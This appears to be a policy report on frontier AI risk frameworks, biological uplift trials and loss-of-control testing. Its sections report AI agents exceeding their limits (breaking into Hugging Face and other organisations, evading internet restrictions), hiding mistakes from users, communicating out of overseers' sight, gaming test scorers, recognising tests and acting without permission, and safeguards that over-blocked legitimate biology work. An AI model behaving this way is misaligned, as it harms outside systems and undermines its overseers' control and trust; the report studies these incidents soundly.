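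Parts of the old category remain under other names. In 2023, OpenAI put its tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion. The 2025 version mentions deception under "undermining safeguards" and social engineering under "long-range autonomy".

### Demoting a risk that is hard to measure

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list to its research list for a different reason. It pointed out that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that building a nuclear weapon also requires fissile material and special equipment, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. The need for material and equipment is a reason to think the risk is lower, but secrecy is only a reason to think that OpenAI cannot measure the risk.

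The same problem affects loss of control. OpenAI split its old autonomy category into three and kept only self-improvement on the tracked list. It moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the research list because its descriptions of how they could cause harm were not mature enough. That is a fair description of the science, but people usually understand new risks least, so a rule that requires a good test before a risk gets full attention will tend to admit new dangers late. The research list reduces this problem by committing OpenAI to work on the missing tests, although it sets no deadline.

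OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer categories and the greater emphasis on autonomous replication and evading safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that key risks had been "downgraded and excluded" and warned that OpenAI's list of changes was incomplete. If he is right, anyone who wants to know what OpenAI dropped has to compare the two versions line by line.

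### Manipulation comes back

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The new category covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations on a scale that causes severe harm. Google DeepMind said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

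So two leading companies with access to similar public research reached opposite conclusions about closely related risks within half a year. They may have been answering slightly different questions, since OpenAI's category measured how convincing a model was, while Google DeepMind's concerns the resulting harm. The EU's Code of Practice, which names harmful manipulation and which Google signed, came out between the two decisions, in July 2025. It may have encouraged Google DeepMind's decision, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

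The law had a clearer effect on OpenAI. On 28 May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with the Code and California's SB 53. This framework covers the Code's four named risks, including harmful manipulation, and defines loss of control using wording from both the Code and California's law. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so persuasion returned to OpenAI's published policies but not to its list of tracked risks.

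Manipulation returned as a risk category, but in a weak form. The governance framework sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still prefers to monitor for it after release rather than test for it before.

That seems to conflict with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four named risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a research group that evaluates AI models, accordingly commits its imaginary developer to tiers for every risk it selects. OpenAI's document is only the public summary of its framework for the EU, so the AI Office may have seen more. Still, under the Code, OpenAI has had to write about a risk it had decided not to track, and the AI Office can now ask OpenAI for the tiers.

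Similarly, nuclear weapons are on the list as part of CBRN, but the two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

| Date | Developer | What happened to the category |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Cyberattack, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy enter as tracked risks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion leaves the framework |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Nuclear and radiological capabilities move from tracked to research |
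| April 2025 | OpenAI | Autonomy splits: self-improvement stays tracked, while long-range autonomy and replication move to research |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Sandbagging and undermining safeguards enter as research categories |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation enters |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Harmful manipulation and loss of control enter a separate framework written for legal compliance |

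### After the Hugging Face attack

The attack in July 2026 gave OpenAI a reason to change its list of risk categories again. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite, needed because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI's announcement named no new categories.

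OpenAI did change when its safeguards apply. Before the attack, it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Other training and testing with tools could go unmonitored. By mid-August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, its next model, the rule covered all tool use. OpenAI made these changes within weeks, although it estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

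A new category might not have helped much in July. OpenAI had already warned, in the cybersecurity entry of its 2025 framework, that a model able to hack and to act alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring. It wrote that the company could then lose its ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI gave this warning fifteen months before the attack but was not monitoring all the places where the danger could arise.

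Changes to the framework itself have been slower. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, but still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects them after release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by late November. By then, its list of tracked risks had stayed the same for nineteen months, longer than the EU took to pass the Omnibus, even though the company can change the list in ten weeks.

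It is also unclear who is responsible for the list. The 2023 framework assigned a Preparedness team to maintain it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI has started to publish more of the evidence that could justify a new risk category. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a policy, announced in September, of disclosing cases in which models misbehave in new ways or contradict assumptions about safety. The first six cases included models that wrote instructions to themselves to hide mistakes from users, and models that used an internal software repository as a message board. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, but it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside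 researchers and regulators.

### Changing the consequences instead

A company can also keep its risk categories but change how it responds when a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic did this in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the earlier policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This change matters more than most changes to a list of risks, but comparing the lists would not reveal it.

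Under OpenAI's framework, the company may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

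Both policies openly make a company's precautions depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's published reasons for removing persuasion from its list were about the nature of the risk, and the policies don't show that competition was the cause. But the executives who decide what to track are also responsible for sales and release dates. If they dropped a category because testing for it was delaying products, they could give the same kind of reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

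Legal duties can make such a decision easier to see. OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to reassess the document at least once a year and to publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI still writes the document, but it cannot quietly drop one of the four risks while bound by the Code.

### The British and American testing institutes

Government testers have changed their priorities almost as informally. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry.

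The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, "such as" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. His examples did not include loss of control, but his wording did not rule it out. He also wanted CAISI to assess foreign AI systems.

A minister narrowed each institute's work with an announcement, which needed no vote in the legislature. A successor could widen it in the same way.

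Both institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the American institute access to their major new models before and after release. Either institute could immediately begin testing models already on the market for manipulation, but it would need the developer's consent to test an unreleased one. A developer that had dropped manipulation from its own list might see no reason to agree.

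## How long does it take to build a usable test for chemical and biological misuse?

For biological weapons, a regulator could order some tests on the day a law named the risk, because researchers have already written them. It takes much longer to find out whether a model helps an untrained person in a laboratory. The largest public trial of that question took four people over a year and ended without a clear answer. Developers had released newer models by the time the results came out. This is current as of early December 2026.

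### From a named risk to a decision

A statute that names biological misuse does not specify what to measure. Before a test can support a decision, someone has to settle six things:

1. The threat model: who might cause the harm, with what skills and money, and where a model would help them.
2. The capability threshold: how much help is too much.
3. A measurable task: a harmless substitute for the dangerous work, with a clear standard for success.
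4. A comparison group: similar people who attempt the same task without the model.
5. A safeguards test: whether refusals and filters stop the released version from giving dangerous help.
6. A decision rule: what the developer or regulator does after each possible result, including an unclear one.

A regulator with good advisers could probably write the threat model and the threshold in a few weeks. These choices affect what every later result means. A trial with students, for example, reveals little about how much a model could help a team of trained virologists. Designing the task and recruiting the comparison group take the longest. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they need safe tasks that require the same skills, and people willing to attempt them without the model's help.

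The safeguards test has to count both the harmful requests a model fails to refuse or redirect and the harmless ones it fails to help with. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over several kinds of harm. Because Beam is an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it can also try to train the refusals away, so the results of its capability tests matter more.

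### Question sets, experts and trials

Question sets are the easiest tests to repeat. Specialists write hard problems once, and a developer can then run them on each new model in the days or few weeks between the end of training and release. METR (2026), which had a researcher on the laboratory trial, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a leading question set, cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research more broadly, cost $2.9 million.

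A low score on these tests is more useful than a high one. While models did worse than experts, developers could cite the scores as evidence that the models were not dangerous. They could no longer do so after early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. Question sets also quickly become too easy. Models soon came close to the maximum score on parts of LAB-Bench (2024). Its harder successor, *LABBench2* (2026), has more than 1,900 tasks.

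In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge whether its advice would work. They can follow up a strange answer or try problems outside any question set. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes this kind of red-teaming alongside question sets and trials of uplift in planning an attack. Red-teaming by itself has no comparison group, so it gives an informed opinion of the model but doesn't measure uplift. Experts also ask better questions than novices and notice more of the wrong answers, so they may overestimate how much a novice would gain.

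A controlled uplift trial randomly gives some participants access to models and others only the internet, then compares their performance. The quicker kind takes place entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models outperformed the internet-only group and, on some tasks, experts. Across eight sets of tasks, the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review. The review contrasts this with much weaker results from the laboratory.

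| Method | Cost | Time | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | $0.4 million to $2.9 million to build | Days to run on a new model | Whether a model knows less than experts | Models soon reach the top scores |
| Expert red-teaming | Mainly specialists' time | Days or weeks | Whether a model's advice on hard problems is right | No comparison group |
| Laboratory uplift trial | $1.9 million for the 2025 trial | More than a year for the first one | Whether people succeed more often with a model | Results arrive after newer models |

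### The trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could do, not how well the safeguards worked.

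Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five low-risk tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team had registered in advance its main measure, which was success at all three "core" tasks.

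Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). A group of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without.

The group with models did slightly better on most other measures. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed nearly every intermediate step. In the cell culture task, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. Even so, participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

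Hong and colleagues later combined the five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that access to models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from making a novice about a quarter less likely to succeed to making success more than two and a half times as likely. They put the probability that the effect was positive at 85.5%, which is suggestive but not conclusive. They designed this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

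The registered measure is even less precise, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (the matching upper figures are a coincidence). If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% to 6.6%.

The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the success rates the team observed, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success nearly two times in three. The standard formula suggests that researchers would need around 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

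Whether the trial rules out an important effect therefore depends on the threshold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. A fivefold effect is far outside both intervals, so the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not help these novices that much. But a regulator whose threshold was a doubling still would not know whether the models had crossed it.

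The tasks are also an imperfect measure of the real danger. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so success would not have proved that they could make a weapon. But someone with months to practise might get more out of a model than these participants did. Two in five of those with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped the model diagnose what had gone wrong.

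### The models changed before the results arrived

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after it ended and nearly eight months after it began. Design, ethics approval and recruitment took more time before the trial started. METR counted four frontier model launches during the trial. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last week.

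Newer models might have produced a different result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and looked closely at one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. The original analysis suggested that 56 of the 60 participants with access to models who reached this stage had asked for the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them then used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

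The success rate in the practical part may therefore have been as high as 41%. Some failures that looked like clumsiness probably came from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it does not measure that uplift.

Nobody appears to have published a finished laboratory trial of 2026 models. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* described a small planning trial with no laboratory work, and laboratory trials that were still in their early stages. The best public evidence on how much AI helps novices in a laboratory therefore comes from models more than a year old.

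METR proposes running trials about every six months and using question sets for the models released in between. Each trial could cover several models, because most costs are fixed once researchers have recruited the participants. At $1.9 million, the 2025 trial cost less than LAB-Bench, and METR thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Its proposal depends on being able to undo a release. If a trial reveals a problem, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but not on copies that people have already downloaded.

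### How developers decide while they wait

In July 2025, about three weeks after the trial began, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches this threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create known biological or chemical threats (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but turned on the matching safeguards as a precaution. It made the same decision for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August, before the trial had ended.

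NTI's *Risky Business* praised the first decision as the kind of precaution that other developers should adopt. Hong and colleagues' results later suggested that models of that period were less dangerous than many experts had feared. The results did not show that OpenAI was wrong, because they did not rule out that models doubled a novice's chances. Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

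Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use them. CB-1 concerns weapons that someone has already developed. To reach CB-2, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

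Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce experts. Even so, it released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

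Comparing a model with its predecessor is quick, but it works only if the earlier judgement was right. Anthropic was not certain about Mythos 5.1, and in June it had found the decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, a developer could keep concluding that none of them has crossed the threshold.

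The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, but Anthropic reworded it to require a model that could replace top specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet because a model can help experts a great deal without replacing any of them. Mythos 5 might have crossed the old threshold.

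A trial like Hong and colleagues' could provide evidence about CB-1 but would be of little use for CB-2. To test for CB-2, researchers would have to recruit teams of experts, decide what counts as success in work nobody has done before, and supervise research that could itself be dangerous. Both of Anthropic's thresholds also cover chemical weapons, but the trial tested only biological skills.

Precautionary safeguards can block harmless scientific work. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too much legitimate work. The model continued to block dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If a regulator requires strong safeguards before anyone has measured uplift, it should expect them to block some legitimate work too,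 and give developers a way to correct those mistakes.

### What a regulator could require on the first day

As soon as a law lists biological misuse, the regulator could require each developer to submit a threat model and a threshold, run existing question sets and pay for outside specialists to question the model. It could require tests of the safeguards on harmful and harmless requests. It could also turn OpenAI's precaution into a rule, so that a developer who cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold must apply the stronger safeguards. METR warns that safeguards can take months to build, so developers would need to start building them before a trial showed they were necessary.

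The regulator would have to wait for a measurement of uplift in the laboratory. For novices doing biology, it could reuse the 2025 trial's design and would already know roughly how often people succeed without models. A repeat should therefore be faster, although it would need either more participants or tasks that more people can complete.

For chemical weapons, the regulator would have less existing work to build on. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, mentions chemical synthesis and trials with PhD students only as possible extensions of its method. A regulator that wanted either would probably wait more than a year for a first result, which could be as unclear as the one from 2025. It would have to decide in advance what developers must do if the result is unclear. It could reasonably demand more evidence from developers of open-weight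 models before release, because they could not act on a worrying result afterwards.

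## Can testing before release catch loss of control?

Testing before release can catch some loss of control, but an agent can do damage earlier, while its developer is still training or testing it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in real use. This account is current as of early December 2026.

### Three incidents before release

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in these training runs started leaving messages for one another on 12 May and got onto the internet on 26 May, both without permission. An internal team noticed this in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. They fixed the affected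 system, and tests of the models' hacking skills resumed.

From 11 July, agents in those tests broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. The internal research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, also copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

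The tests were riskier than ordinary use. OpenAI wanted to know what the models were capable of, so it left out many of the protections in the versions it sells, and its monitors of the models' reasoning were not running. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal setup could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Testers often have to remove safeguards to measure a dangerous capability, so a law that requires more of these tests also creates more opportunities for an escape.

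On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model ("Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", July 2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In a list of complaints reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from that claim.

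The third incident did much less harm. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

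A release gate, a rule that keeps a model off the market until it passes a test, would have done little in any of these cases.

| Model | What it was doing | Where a release gate would have stood |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model, July | Test of hacking skills | Nowhere: OpenAI did not plan to release the model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | The same test | Already partly behind it: partners had GPT-5.6 from 26 June |
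| Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, tests from April | Misconfigured cybersecurity tests | At each model's release, with no check on how Anthropic ran its tests |
| Anthropic's internal model | Misconfigured cybersecurity tests | Nowhere, unless Anthropic decided to release it |
| OpenAI's model of 20 September | Training | Well ahead: OpenAI abandoned the model before it got there |

Release tests catch some of the behaviour that could lead to loss of control. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

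Other faults appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that a limited number of employees tried on long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and built new tests based on those failures. Internal use was in effect a further test, but the model could affect real systems while it was being tested.

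### The case for duties before release

An agent can cause harm as soon as it can run code, use tools or reach a network. Developers give models some of these abilities during training, more during testing, and often the most during internal use. Safeguards may be weakest at these stages, so a duty that starts at release leaves out much of the period in which an agent could escape.

The law could instead impose different duties at each stage. During training, a developer would have to isolate the model, monitor it and be able to stop it quickly. The developer would have to check the isolation again before testing the model with reduced safeguards, and review the model's safety before employees used it for real work. OpenAI already does much of this voluntarily. It reviews safety before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and it now trains frontier models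 without live internet access.

Companies' legal compliance documents cover less. OpenAI applies the risk assessments in its Frontier Governance Framework to released models, but to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. Calvin complains that Anthropic's equivalent document has no binding provisions on internal use. The FRONTIER Act would also cover internal use if Congress passed it.

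These duties would slow AI development and use a lot of computing power. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The new monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. The pause after the September incident lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Safety and alignment research was also delayed because OpenAI had to move it into the new secure environments, although it gave that research priority.

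A company that takes on these burdens alone may fall behind its competitors. OpenAI made this argument on 30 November, when it proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). A legal requirement would reduce the disadvantage, at least among companies subject to the same law.

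Such a duty needs a starting threshold that a regulator can check. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because those values come from its internal code. A company could therefore dispute whether its model had reached the threshold, and a regulator would have trouble proving that it had.

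Supervision would also take a lot of skilled staff. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack. Their visit mainly covered one week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and June. A regulator with legal powers could choose its own dates, but it couldn't examine every training experiment this closely.

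Requiring official approval for every training run would probably be a mistake. With standing duties on companies to isolate models, monitor them and report incidents, the same number of inspectors could cover far more activity. The authority could then focus most closely on the most capable models and on companies that had already had a model escape.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. If a model's safety scores improved over the same period, it would be hard to tell whether the model had become safer or only better at spotting tests.

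More recent work suggests that knowing it is being watched can make a model behave either better or worse. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes a study of models that often think about how a test or a training task works. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising and thinks that what the models believed the tests were for may partly explain it.

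The July attack was a much more harmful example of this. The agents knew they were in a test, and this seems to have made them behave worse. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

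A regulator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than test behaviour. But in OpenAI's study, the models that did better in tests also tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use such a test to choose the safer of two models, but would have less reason to trust the exact failure rate.

Test designers also have to keep improving their tests. OpenAI warns that the next generation of models may easily detect that a test is artificial even if the current one does not. A regulator would therefore need to be able to replace its tests, and somebody would have to keep checking whether test results still match how models behave in use. OpenAI has also found that monitoring generally becomes harder as models become more capable, so developers cannot rely on it to make up for weak tests.

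### How much do clean runs prove?

Even if a model behaves the same in tests and in use, a test can only rule out fairly frequent failures. Suppose loss of control occurs in a share *p* of a model's runs. The chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If they all do, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small values of *p*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

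If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A model that failed at that rate across a million daily tasks would fail 10,000 times a day. A tester would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to support a rate below one in 100,000.

Suppose the true failure rate is one in a thousand. The model would get through 300 runs without a failure about 74% of the time, so it would probably pass the test. If a company then started 1,200 agents, roughly the number in the July attack, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would fail. One failure in 1,200 would be acceptable for many kinds of error, but with loss of control, a single agent might be enough to do serious harm or draw in others.

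The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and representative, and the July runs were neither. The agents influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this. The trouble was also concentrated in the hardest tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. A tester who used only the other 700 could have collected many clean runs and learned little about what the agents do when they get stuck.

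The UK AI Security Institute recorded a much higher rate of misbehaviour in July, with unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could be from about 4% to 15%. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, were working through a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. OpenAI says the Institute considered the actions unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and were unnecessary for the task. In one case, a model's setup on the real internet did not work, and OpenAI found no sign that any outside system had used it.

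GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior rate of about 8% in these tests can't be applied to ordinary conversations, because most users never ask a model to attack a network, and a model with an attack to complete has far more reason to look for outside resources. ChatGPT's normal setup may also lower the rate substantially. If it cut a rate of 8.2% by a factor of a hundred, as in OpenAI's experiment, the result would be about 0.08%, and a tester would need some 3,700 runs without misbehavior to support a claim that the rate is that low. This is only an illustration, because the 8.2% rate and the hundredfold reduction come from different tests.

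The test is still relevant to a regulator because some customers will use models for real security work, and others will remove the safeguards if they can. A rule on loss of control should therefore require separate failure rates for ordinary use, hard tasks with tools, and tests with reduced safeguards, since a single average would hide the differences.

Capability measurements can be unclear too. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. It gives some idea of how long an agent could pursue a goal without help. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three incompatible figures and did not regard them as robust. One reason such figures can differ is that an evaluator can count a run in which the model cheats as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and the choice can change the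 result a great deal. If a law applied stricter duties above a certain time horizon, a developer would prefer the lowest figure, so the law would have to state how to count cheating as well as the threshold.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers would support that argument with test results and other evidence.

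A simple safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors will detect it if it does, and that someone will then stop the run before it does harm. If each of these protections failed one time in twenty, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in 8,000 times. A developer would need about 24,000 clean runs to show a failure rate that low by testing alone. But an agent that can attack its developer's own systems may disable several protections at once, so the case would also need evidence that the protections fail independently.

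This structure helps explain what went wrong on 20 September. OpenAI said its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The monitors did raise an alert, but the run continued for hours. OpenAI has since cut its research clusters off from the internet, and it can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家.

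Eight days after that incident, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. These would cover the model's training, isolation and monitoring. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which training must stop, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. A 10% limit, for example, would have stopped the 2025 run in which test awareness reached 20.6%.

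Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. These incentives are useful, but all of the reviewers work for the company whose product they might delay, so they would have more to lose by vetoing a run than an outside reviewer would.

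The proposal is also too narrow because it covers reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation, so a safety case for training alone might not have stopped it. A careful one could still have drawn attention to the warning signs in May and June. OpenAI itself calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear power.

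In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts whether the method works for advanced AI at all. An engineer normally starts by drawing a boundary around the system and describing the conditions in which it will operate. Both steps are difficult for a general-purpose agent. In July, the danger came from a group of agents in supposedly separate tests and the shared software they used to communicate, so an engineer who had drawn the boundary around a single agent would have missed most of it. The operating conditions are hard to list because people can use the model for almost anything.

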